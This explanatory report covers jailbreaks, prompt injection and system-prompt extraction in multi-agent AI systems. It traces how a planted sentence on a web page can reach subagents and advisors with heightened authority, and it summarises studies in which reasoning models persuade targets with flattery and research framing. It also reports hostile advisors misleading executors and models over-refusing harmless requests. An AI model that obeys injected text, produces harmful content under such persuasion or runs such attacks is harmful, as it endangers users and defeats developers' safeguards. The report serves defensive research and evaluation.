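# Jailbreaks and prompt leaks through guidance passed from one AI model to another

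## How one model's text becomes another model's input

Large language models are programs that take in text and produce more text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse certain requests, and developers who build products on these models usually add their own instructions, called the system prompt, which users do not normally see. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safety training should prevent, and a prompt leak exposes the system prompt. In the most familiar form of each, a person types a cleverly worded message to a chatbot.

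Many products now run several models together, and much of what a model reads in them comes from another model. This report calls such text guidance. It may be a plan, advice, reasoning or a delegated task, and the model that reads it may act on it. Guidance can contain a jailbreak or a demand for the system prompt, just as a person's message can, and it sometimes arrives under a label that gives it more authority than its source deserves.

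Passing text from one model to another is an ordinary product feature. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide describes a main model that starts others, gives each a task, sends them messages and combines their results. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the beta release to July 2026. Each model is an agent, meaning it works in steps and can use tools such as a browser, files or a command line. The agent that divides the task is called the orchestrator, and the agents that receive parts of it are called subagents. Subagents can start their own subagents, and OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the number of levels, so a sentence may pass through several models before any person sees it.

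### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the end user, assistant messages from the model itself, and tool messages from programs such as a search engine. Software then turns the list into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and inserts markers called role tags to show where each message begins and who sent it. The network processes a developer's instruction and the text of a web page in the same way, and only the role tags distinguish them, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026).

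The application assigns the roles, so a tag records a programmer's decision about a piece of text, and that decision can be imprecise. The Spec describes the user role both as input from end users and as a "catch-all" for data that someone wants the model to have. Under the Spec, developers can also submit assistant messages that the model never wrote.

Tags are useful only if the model gives different weight to different roles, and early chat models did this poorly. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's system prompt. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full administrative rights. To address it, they trained models at OpenAI to give system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and then tool outputs.

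Under the ranking, a model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with higher-ranked ones. If the system prompt tells the model to act as a car salesman and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should comply because the request fits the developer's purpose. If the user demands a car for a dollar, the model should answer as though the demand were absent, or refuse if that is impossible. Wallace and colleagues generated training examples of both kinds and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on them. Defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests.

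The idea is still in use, although GPT-3.5 is long out of date. The 2025 Spec has six levels, from "root" rules that nobody can override down to "No Authority", which covers assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes to this order in the August 2026 revision. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the training method to five levels. A model trained this way may still misidentify the speaker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) traces successful attacks to a gap between the tags and the model's internal representation of who is speaking.

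Neither the 2024 ranking nor the Spec's list of roles includes a role for another model, so an application that passes text between models has to give that text a role designed for a different source. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the intended character and conduct of the company's Claude models, a Claude orchestrator counts as an operator (the business that deploys the model) or a user when it instructs its subagents. Whatever the subagents send back counts as information, and the orchestrator need not obey any instructions in it.

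### A travel report by three agents

Suppose someone asks for a report on a long weekend in Lisbon. A planner divides the work, a web reader looks up hotels and museum hours, and a writer turns the notes into a report. In a typical product the text would travel like this:

| Text | Who wrote it | Who reads it | Label on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a report | The traveller | Planner | User message |
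| Search task | Planner | Web reader | User message |
| Hotel page | A stranger | Web reader | Tool result |
| Notes on hotels | Web reader | Planner | Tool result |
| Writing task, with the notes pasted in | Planner | Writer | User message |

Suppose a hotel owner has put a sentence on the page asking any AI system to rank the hotel first. The web reader receives it as a tool result, at the bottom of the hierarchy, and a well-trained model ignores it. But the web reader might copy the sentence into its notes, and the planner might paste those notes into the writer's task. The writer then receives the sentence inside a user message, so ordinary copying has given it more authority without anyone forging a tag.

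*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this change of label in real coding products, where the software gives a subagent its delegated task as a user message even though another model wrote it. In one comparison, a model declined a harmful request that it had read in a file, but a subagent running the same model carried out the request when the main agent delegated it. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the subagent also started in a new conversation that didn't include the main agent's earlier steps.

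That loss of context is part of the normal design. In Anthropic's software for building agents, an ordinary subagent receives none of the parent's conversation. The parent passes down only a written task and gets back only the subagent's final message. The writer in the Lisbon case could not check its task against what the traveller had asked for. Anthropic's software scans the returning message for text that imitates role markers or its own control tags, and neutralizes it by inserting a backslash. It never deletes or rewords anything, and a plain English sentence recommending a hotel would pass through unchanged.

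### How guidance turns harmful

The writing model may be hostile because someone instructed it to be, and researchers routinely use such attacker models. Hofer and colleagues adapted a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which an attacker model drafts several candidate inputs for a safety-trained target model, an evaluator model scores the target's responses, and the attacker model revises the more promising drafts. Capable attacker models produced more effective attacks, though some safety-trained attacker models refused to take part.

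In the Lisbon example, hostile text has influenced a web reader that is not itself malicious. Paul and Nandy (2026) studied this situation in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, using a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. The attacker controlled some of the content the agents read but none of the agents. Attacks through user input succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 43% for tool outputs, 31% for messages between agents, and 28% for attacks on the orchestrator's coordination. These figures probably overstate the danger for current systems, because Paul and Nandy tested models from 2024 and reported the highest rate among three models for each type of attack. They still show that attacks through messages between agents succeeded more often than attacks through user input, and a filter on user input never inspects those messages.

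A model's accurate output can also cause harm when someone moves it into another conversation. For example, a planning model might correctly note that a traveller has approved a booking. If someone pastes that note into another agent's conversation, it becomes a false authorisation. Developers can submit assistant messages that the model never wrote, so a person can also present one model's text to a second model as the second model's own earlier output. Retraining the planner would not help, because its original note was accurate.

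### Two harms and three kinds of attack

A target model may produce harmful output or take a harmful action, such as writing dangerous instructions or sending a private file to a stranger, or it may disclose its hidden instructions, known as the system prompt. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, write that system prompts commonly contain the model's role, its safety policies, the rules for its tools, and business logic that the developer would rather keep from competitors. Wallace and colleagues add that some contain passwords, and that knowing the prompt helps with other attacks. An attacker who recovers only the meaning of the instructions, perhaps by piecing together several answers, has most of what an exact copy would provide.

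Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different failures, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak defeats safety training, and the attacker is usually the user. It need not contradict anything in the system prompt. In a prompt injection, a model wrongly obeys instructions in text from an untrusted source. The resulting action may be innocent in itself, such as sending an email, and wrong only because nobody entitled to request it did so. Prompt extraction means recovering a hidden system prompt by any method.

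Prompt injection, jailbreaking and prompt extraction can each succeed alone. If the hotel owner's sentence works, the prompt injection has succeeded, but recommending a hotel breaks no safety rule and reveals no secret. A traveller can jailbreak the writer without any outside text by persuading it to produce forbidden material, or may extract its prompt just by asking for it. The attacks can also combine, as when a hostile web page gets the web reader to copy its own system prompt into its notes. Nayan and colleagues warn that success at one aim does not establish success at another, so a model that resists jailbreaks may still reveal its instructions.

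### What an attack success rate measures

Studies of these attacks usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that in jailbreak studies this is normally the share of goals an attacker achieves, despite the name, rather than the share of attacks that work. A goal is something like one forbidden request. A study that makes 50 attempts at each of 100 requests has 5,000 attacks but only 100 goals, and its success rate depends heavily on how many attempts count towards each goal.

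If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 1% and *K* is 392, that chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a real comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and a rival scored 31% on the same model. The first method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the rival on a single response. In their own test, they sent harmful requests without any jailbreak technique to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

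Agent studies have the same difficulty. The strongest attack that Hofer and colleagues ran against GPT-5 scored about 5% on their attack success rate and 30% on a measure that allows four independent attempts, and either number could be reported as the main result.

A study also needs a judge, human or automated, to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and the judge makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is the judge's true-positive rate times α, plus its false-positive rate times (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge undercounts successes for one model and overcounts them for the other. Comparisons between models can therefore be wrong even when a study uses the same judge throughout.

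Results also depend on the threshold for success. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 10 needs a cut-off, and a test of prompt extraction needs a rule for how much of the text an attacker must recover. When Nayan and colleagues put their own detector in front of several models, the remaining leakage was between 0.00 and 0.01 if only exact matches counted, and between 0.01 and 0.09 if partial matches also counted. Hofer and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by checking the simulated environment after each run to see whether the email had been sent or the money had moved. That works for actions, but there is no such check for whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous.

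The choice of test requests can distort an attack's measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political category, they judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one. Answering any of the other nine still counts against a model as much as helping with a crime.

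## Advice from one model to another: Advisor Models and Anthropic's advisor tool

An advisor is a model that only gives advice, and an executor is the model that receives the advice and does the task. Advice is a mild form of guidance because the executor can ignore it. Developers pair the two models because good advice improves results, but only if the executor follows it. An attacker who managed to influence the advice would benefit from the same tendency to follow it.

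### Training a small model to advise a larger one

Companies that sell access to their strongest models rarely let customers retrain them freely. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked around this by training a second, much smaller model and leaving the large one unchanged. They call the method Advisor Models and first released it in October 2025. The small model, or advisor, reads a task and writes advice in ordinary English. Software adds the advice to the large model's prompt, and the large model answers. A scoring rule then grades the answer, and the grade serves as the advisor's reward.

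The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the advisor write several pieces of advice for the same task and compares their rewards. A piece that earns reward *R* has an advantage of (*R* − *m*) / *s*, where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the pieces. Training makes advice with a positive advantage more likely and advice with a negative advantage less likely, without anyone having to write examples of good advice.

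In one test, models received a person's tax profile and the full filing instructions, and had to calculate the amount owed or refunded. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone and 76.8% with a trained advisor. The same advisor raised the stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%, although it had never trained with that model. The paper's headline gain of 27.4% is this relative increase, measured on only 25 test problems.

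In a second test the executor fixed software bugs, and the reward favoured speed. A failed attempt earned 0, and a successful one earned 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40, so a fix in 10 steps earned 0.875 and a fix in 30 steps earned 0.625. With a trained advisor, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the same 61.2% of problems in 14.4 steps on average, down from 19.1. Gemini 3 Pro went from 31.7 steps to 26.3, a saving of about 17%. (The abstract credits Gemini 3 Pro with a 24.6% saving, but that figure matches Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

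Advice helped less when the executor already knew the subject. For translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, a trained advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 on a measure of similarity to the correct translation. GPT-5 gained only 1.6 points. On ordinary maths problems, Asawa and colleagues found no significant gain.

The advisors were best at learning unstated preferences. In one experiment, each imaginary user had a hidden preferred length for reviews, and the reward was 1 / (1 + |*L* − *P*| / *P*), where *L* is the review's length and *P* the preferred length. For a user who wanted ten words, the untrained advisor wrongly assumed a preference for detail and recommended 500 to 600 words. After training, it recommended eight to ten. The average reward reached 0.94 out of 1.

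That formula measures only length, so a ten-word review full of falsehoods would also have received the maximum score. The purpose of the advice depends only on the reward. *PISmith* (2026) and *Learning to Inject* (2026) start from the same algorithm but train attacker models by rewarding successful prompt injections.

The tax experiment also shows how an executor handles poor advice. Before its training, the advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 64.8% to 52.0%, a net loss of about one correct answer in five. The experiment used a version of the method in which the executor makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the executor revises. Asawa and colleagues designed this version partly to guard against harmful advice. They also found that advisors trained for an unrelated task did not measurably lower performance on maths problems. That is reassuring about irrelevant advice,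 but they did not test hostile advice.

### Anthropic's advisor tool, step by step

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) announced a commercial version on April 9. It reverses the sizes, so that a cheaper Claude model does the work and consults a stronger one, which returns "a plan, a correction, or a stop signal". In Anthropic's own tests with the models available that month, Sonnet with an Opus advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher on a multilingual coding benchmark than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. On a web research benchmark, an advisor raised the score of Haiku, a smaller model, from 19.7% to 41.2%.

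The current documentation, Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, describes a consultation in four steps:

1. The executor calls the advisor as it would call any other tool, but with an empty input. It chooses when to ask, and anything it writes in the input field never reaches the advisor.
2. Anthropic's server forwards the executor's full transcript to the advisor as quoted context. The transcript includes the developer's system prompt, the descriptions of the tools, earlier messages, tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn.
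3. The advisor works under a separate system prompt from Anthropic and has no tools. It reasons and then writes its advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens. The server discards the reasoning.
4. The advice returns to the executor as a tool result, and the executor carries on with the task.

All four steps normally happen within one request to Anthropic's server. The developer then receives a copy of the advice, in plain text if the advisor is Claude Opus 4.8 and encrypted if it is the newer Opus 5.5. The developer sends that copy back with later requests, so the advice stays in the conversation after the step that prompted it.

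When Asawa and colleagues let the executor, a large model, decide when to consult the advisor, it rarely did. Anthropic reports the same tendency in coding tasks, and its suggested system prompt for these tasks specifies when the executor should call the advisor. The prompt also describes the advisor as a stronger reviewer and instructs the executor to give the advice "serious weight". The prompt is optional, but any developer who wants the advertised benefit has a reason to use it.

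### How untrusted text could reach the executor

In another version of the Lisbon trip, one executor searches and writes, and can consult an advisor. The hotel page arrives as a tool result containing the owner's planted sentence, which the executor ignores. When the executor asks for advice, the server forwards the page along with everything else. A well-trained advisor should treat the sentence as material to assess. If it instead recommends the hotel because it obeyed the sentence or took the owner's praise as fact, the recommendation comes back in the advisor's own words. The executor can no longer tell that the idea came from the hotel owner, and its system prompt may include an instruction to take the advice seriously.

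This route is inferred from the documented design, and there appears to be no published test of it on Anthropic's tool. It is plausible because the prompt suggested in the documentation tells the executor to find files and fetch sources before it first consults the advisor, so the transcript often contains outside text by the time the advisor sees it.

The advisor may also respond to text in the transcript that addresses it. Anthropic's documentation on requesting shorter advice says that the advisor follows instructions addressed to it directly "much more reliably than third-person descriptions". The most effective placement that Anthropic tested was a line in the user's message. This is weak evidence that the advisor would follow a stranger's instructions on a web page, since a developer's request for brevity is harmless and the advisor may well treat tool results with more suspicion. But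 it does show that the advisor can act on instructions inside a quoted transcript.

The closest published parallel is *Compaction Laundering* (2026), which examines what happens to the source of each statement when coding agents shorten long conversations by having a model summarise them. The summary format has no field for origin, so a note from a project's README file looks identical to a note from the user. Every summary loses this information, even without any forgery. In a stronger attack, a file contains a forged user label, the summary records the forged line as a user's instruction, and the agent later receives it as a real user message. Anthropic's tool returns advice as a tool result, so nothing in the tool would give the advice a user's label. The loss of sources applies to advice more directly, because advice also rewrites a longer text and need not identify its sources.

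The advisor also receives the system prompt. The executor already has it, so the advisor gives the executor no new secret to reveal. But the developer's instructions can now also appear in the advice, possibly in paraphrase, and an application that shows plain-text advice to its users could expose those instructions even if nobody tries to extract the prompt.

The advisor may also make the whole system safer. It is at least as capable as the executor, and it receives the traveller's original request along with the hotel page, unlike an ordinary subagent, which receives only a written task. It could therefore detect the planted sentence and advise the executor to ignore it. A guard model that sends safety advice relies on the same arrangement. Anthropic's published benchmarks do not measure whether an advisor stops more injections than it passes on.

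### The price of trusting advice less

Executors already ignore a good deal of useful advice, which gives developers a reason to make them more deferential, when the obvious remedy is to make them more sceptical. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) paired a cheaper Gemini model with a stronger one and trained a small controller to decide when the cheaper model should receive advice. On a set of coding problems, the cheaper model solved 18.0% alone and 48.0% with well-timed advice, while the stronger model solved 62.0% alone. Ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of the remaining failures. Human reviewers confirmed that in these cases the executor had received relevant advice and had not acted on it.

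Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, measured the opposite danger, that an advisor misleads the executor. They gave six frontier models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among malicious websites, choosing the best offer among listings that included a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a vulnerability. GPT-5 advised them with either a helpful or a hostile aim, which they could not see. Helpful advice raised the success rate by 19.9 percentage points on average, and hostile advice lowered it by 40.6.

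The executors could often tell that the advice was bad. When the researchers asked them to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, their ratings averaged −0.47 for hostile advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. Unless asked, the executors apparently either did not make this assessment or did not act on it.

Robinson and colleagues then tried two defences. The first was a warning in the system prompt that the advice might be manipulative. The second, which they call a vigilance harness, asks the model three separate questions: what the advisor recommends, how good the result of that action would be, and what the model would do without advice. The second and third questions leave out the advisor's text, so its wording cannot sway the answers. Adding the reported average changes together gives these results, in percentage points relative to an executor with no advisor:

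| Defence | Hostile advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | −40.6 | +19.9 |
| Warning in the system prompt | −22.5 | +4.3 |
| Vigilance harness | −4.2 | +2.7 |

The harness removed nearly all the damage and nearly all the benefit because of how it decides whether to accept advice. When the advisor and the executor prefer different actions, the harness takes the advisor's only if λ, its score for the advisor's usefulness, is greater than τ, the executor's own estimated success rate. In these tests λ started at 0.5 and τ was around 0.7. Advice rated 0.54, the average for helpful advice, raises λ to only about 0.57 on the first decision, so the harness rejects it. With a less capable executor, τ would be lower and the harness would accept more advice, both good and bad.

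The test sets were small, with four tasks of the first kind and ten of each of the others. The hostile advisor knew the right answer and tried to steer the executor away from it. An honest advisor that had absorbed a planted sentence would probably do less harm. Even so, the executors were models from 2026, and the advice they received was labelled only as a suggestion, whereas Anthropic suggests prompting the executor to be more deferential.

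The prompt makes two exceptions, telling the executor to adapt if a recommended step fails in practice or if a primary source contradicts a specific claim. These catch factual errors, but a recommendation to upload a log file to an outside address may trigger neither, because the upload may work and the recommendation makes no claim that a source could contradict. If the executor's evidence conflicts with the advice, the prompt tells it to consult the advisor again, but the second call forwards the same transcript, including any text that misled the advisor the first time.

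Describing the advisor as stronger may add to its influence. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator could consult four subagents, one of which secretly had a risky goal. In 72.0% of cases where another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on it, averaged over 16 systems. Labels affected which subagents it consulted. When the researchers falsified which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, it obtained the risky response in 74.6% of tasks, up from 25.9%.

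In a trial with one orchestrator model in three agent programs, certifying that the identity labels were genuine raised the score for final harm in all three, in one case from 17.6 to 24.1. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, though final harm still rose slightly in two of the programs. Anthropic runs the advisor on its own servers, so nobody can easily impersonate it. However, Mao and colleagues found that a trustworthy label can make bad advice more influential. The label also doesn't show what the advisor has been reading.

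### Ways to narrow the channel

Several features of Anthropic's design limit what a misled advisor can do. The advisor has no tools, so it cannot send a file or run a command, and any harm requires the executor to act. Developers can cap the number of consultations and the length of the advice, although a harmful instruction can be very short. The empty input prevents the executor from writing the advisor a private message, but this matters less than it seems to because the advisor also receives what the executor has just written in the conversation. Anthropic's suggested prompt relies on this when it has the executor ask the advisor a follow-up question.

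Encryption prevents the developer from reading the advice, so the developer can't scan it for suspicious instructions or use it to work out afterwards why the executor behaved as it did. Bad advice still has the same effect on the executor, because the server decrypts it and places the plain text in the executor's prompt. The developer can do these checks on plain-text advice, but only after the fact, because the executor normally reads the advice and continues within the same request. The developer's next chance to intervene comes when the executor calls one of the developer's own tools, which the developer's software has to run. The developer has no such chance with tools that Anthropic runs, such as web search.

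*AdviSD* (2026) restricts the advice itself, labeling each piece as optional and as applying only to the executor's next response. If the executor follows the label, a bad suggestion stops applying after that response, whereas advice from Anthropic's tool remains in the conversation.

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) goes further by removing most of the advisor's freedom to write. The advisor fills in a form, choosing most values from fixed lists that the developer prepared by studying the executor's past failures. Software then turns each choice into a prewritten sentence. An attacker who influenced such an advisor could make it pick the wrong sentence but could not add a new one. Even with this restriction, the advice raised a commercial agent's score on a benchmark of financial research questions from 52.9% to 56.6%.

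In a simulated online shop, though, a prewritten reminder to select every required option did not help the executor. The executor did better when the advice named the exact option, such as a size or colour copied from the shopper's request. The copied options alone raised the rate of perfect purchases from 3.8% to 19.4%, and the complete advice raised it to 23.2%. Copying was safe here because the words came from the shopper, whom the executor was supposed to obey. If a similar advisor copied values from a seller's page, the seller would write part of the advice.

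## Reasoning models that persuade other models to give harmful answers

An attacker model can also converse with its target directly, posing as an ordinary user. Its messages are correctly labelled with the user role, so the instruction hierarchy offers no protection. The target has to rely on its safety training to recognise a harmful request, however the attacker words it.

Model-written jailbreaks took their present form in 2023. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a method in which an attacker model drafts a prompt, reads the target's reply and a judge's verdict, and revises the prompt. The target sees each draft in a new conversation. PAIR often succeeded within twenty tries, and it worked for 48% of test requests on GPT-4 and none on Claude 2.

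In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used reasoning models as attackers. The target saw every message in the conversation, so an attacker could work up to a request gradually. Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and an attacker could plan there without the target seeing it.

### Four attackers, nine targets and 70 requests

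The researchers gave each attacker a system prompt containing one harmful request, a list of persuasion techniques and advice on handling refusals. Each conversation ran for ten turns with no human involvement. The four attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The nine targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B. The 70 requests covered seven subjects, including cybercrime, weapons and self-harm. Every attacker tried every request on every target, producing 2,520 conversations and 25,200 responses.

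Three judge models scored each response from 0 to 5. Hagendorff and colleagues reserved a score of 5 for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, and counted only responses with that score as jailbreaks.

As a control, they also put the requests directly to the targets. The average score was below 0.5, and even the most compliant target, DeepSeek-V3, reached the top score on only three of the 70 requests.

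### What 97.14% counts

The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any attacker got a top-scoring response from any target at any of the ten turns. Each request had 360 chances to succeed, ten in each of 36 attacker-target pairings. The same overall rate could have come from as few as 68 successful conversations out of 2,520, or 2.7%.

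The real share of successful conversations was higher than 2.7% but far below 97%. The rates by attacker and by target are consistent only with a figure between about 10% and 47%. These are the rates by attacker:

| Attacker | Requests that reached the top score on any target | Average score per response | Refusals by targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 (90%) | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 (87.14%) | 2.19 | 1,014 |
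| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71.43%) | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 (12.86%) | 0.55 | 2,003 |

The targets differed even more. For 63 of the 70 requests, at least one attacker got a top-scoring response from DeepSeek-V3. The count was 43 for GPT-4o, 24 for OpenAI's o4-mini, and two for Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude 4 Sonnet refused in about half of its responses and DeepSeek-V3 in about 4%.

Persuasion had a real effect, but a smaller one than the headline result suggests. Part of the gap between the conversations and the direct control arises because each target had 40 chances to fail in the conversations and only one with a direct request. The average score per response is not affected by the number of chances, and it still rose from below 0.5 to between 1.7 and 2.2 for the three successful attackers.

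### How far to trust the scores

The judges agreed well on roughly how harmful a response was and less well on the exact score. Their intraclass correlation, which measures how closely numerical ratings match, averaged 0.883 out of 1. Cohen's kappa, which measures exact agreement after correcting for chance, averaged 0.516, meaning the judges achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is more relevant here because the headline result depends on one exact score.

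Counting a request as a success if any one of its 360 responses gets the top score also magnifies the effect of judging mistakes. If the judges wrongly gave the top score to one response in 200, and their mistakes were independent, a request would have an 84% chance of at least one false success. That 0.5% error rate would not explain the whole result, because the share of responses with the top score ranged from 2.31% for drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime.

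The three authors scored 100 random responses themselves, and their average scores closely matched the judges'. A random sample of that size would contain only a handful of top-scoring responses, so this check provides little evidence about the threshold. In the preprint, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) rescored the responses from one set of runs on another team's more lenient scale, and the share with the top score rose from 3.1% to 5.7%.

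Hagendorff and colleagues used their own requests because they found many redundant or nonsensical items in existing sets of requests. Grok 3 wrote the requests, and the researchers checked them by hand. Some requests concern mass violence and a few concern skills that hobbyists and security students learn openly, but all count equally. Grok 3 was also a target and a judge, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and a judge. The researchers could not check whether all of the harmful instructions would work.

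### What the attackers did, and how much reasoning helped

The attackers mostly used ordinary social persuasion. Flattery or friendly rapport appeared in 84.75% of their messages, an educational or research purpose in 68.56%, a hypothetical situation in 65.67%, and dense technical language in 44.42%. Many messages contained no persuasion and just asked for more detail.

Most of these techniques were already in the system prompt. When the researchers gave only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attackers appeared unable to succeed. "Autonomous" in the paper's title therefore means that nobody intervened during the conversation, though a person had worked out the general approach and refined the prompt through extensive testing.

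Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning ability was essential. When they gave the same system prompt to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, only four of 900 responses reached the top score. This result comes from only one model and ten requests. DeepSeek-V3's average score of 0.885 was also higher than the 0.55 of Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, so reasoning ability alone was not sufficient.

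Qwen3 235B failed mainly because it often revealed its planned questions to the target, which then refused. It also confused its role and began trying to prevent the jailbreak.

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped early for other reasons. Gemini would thank the target for a harmful answer and ask nothing more. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that the jailbreak had worked, cited safety concerns and withdrew. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, which explains why it had the highest average score even though DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more requests.

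### Refusal by the attacker model

DeepSeek-R1's withdrawals show that a model can object to the attacker's role, but they came after the target had written the harmful text. To prevent the harm, an attacker model would have to refuse when it first received its instructions. Hagendorff and colleagues call on developers to train models to do this.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that most of the models its researchers tried refused to write attacks, even when told that the purpose was safety testing. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, only 16% to 21% of attempts ran to completion, depending on the target, and those were usually weak. The researchers used the Qwen3 family because it complied throughout.

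A real attacker can also choose the most compliant model, so refusals by the others offer little protection. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals by further training, as Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did with 22 models before using them as attackers in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. Refusals are more useful in models that a company keeps on its own servers, where they can keep attackers from using the strongest systems. But refusals also hinder developers, who need capable attacker models to test their own products.

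Defenders can strengthen the target whichever attacker someone chooses. Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed safety reminder to the end of every message the target received. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker on ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring response. The highest score in each conversation averaged 2.55, compared with 4.02 in the main experiment. They did not measure how many harmless requests the reminder would make a target refuse. They also considered filtering outputs with a separate model but expected this to be slow and expensive.

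### Tests on newer targets

The nine targets date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models resist this style of attack much better. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra against eight methods that need no special training, and none succeeded on more than 6.3% of requests. One of the eight, GOAT, is among the methods that Hagendorff and colleagues consider most similar to their own. It also gives an attacker model a list of strategies and lets it hold a conversation, and it succeeded on 0.4% of requests in one set and none in another.

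Training the attacker on the particular target changed the result. Feng and colleagues started with a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and trained it with a version of GRPO, the algorithm behind Advisor Models. The reward here was a harmful reply from the target. On a single attempt at each request, the trained attackers succeeded at these rates on the two request sets, AdvBench and HarmBench:

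| Target | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 53.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.0% | 38.4% |

With ten attempts at each HarmBench request, the rate rose to 91.8% for GPT-5.4 and 95.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Such an attack takes more work than writing a system prompt, because the attacker needs separate training for each of these targets. The training can also fail, as it did for a rival method that was trained on GPT-6 Astra in the same way and reached only about 4%.

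A change of tactics can also work without training. Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026), in *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, had an attacker model claim a harmless purpose at the start and keep its story consistent, while a program chose which parts of the target's replies to pursue. They tested this on 100 AdvBench requests and separated successes in which the target answered the harmful question from those in which it declined but offered an alternative that the judge considered harmful.

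| Target | Attacker | Direct answer | Harmful alternative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen-Plus | 12% | 51% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19% | 60% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen-Plus | 25% | 34% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23% | 13% | 36% |

Two earlier conversational methods scored 2% or less on the same targets and requests. Most of the successes on GPT-5 were harmful alternatives, so the total for GPT-5 depends heavily on where the judge drew the line between a safe alternative and a dangerous one. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much safe help as it can instead of refusing, which makes such alternatives more common. As an attacker, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better against GPT-5 than Qwen-Plus did, even though it is an old model without a reasoning trace. A program that supplies the plan can apparently make up for an attacker's lack of reasoning ability.

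A larger study of Anthropic's models found the same kind of answer. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Franco read a small sample of the confirmed successes in full. About a fifth of them opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content, so a judge that read only the opening would have missed them.

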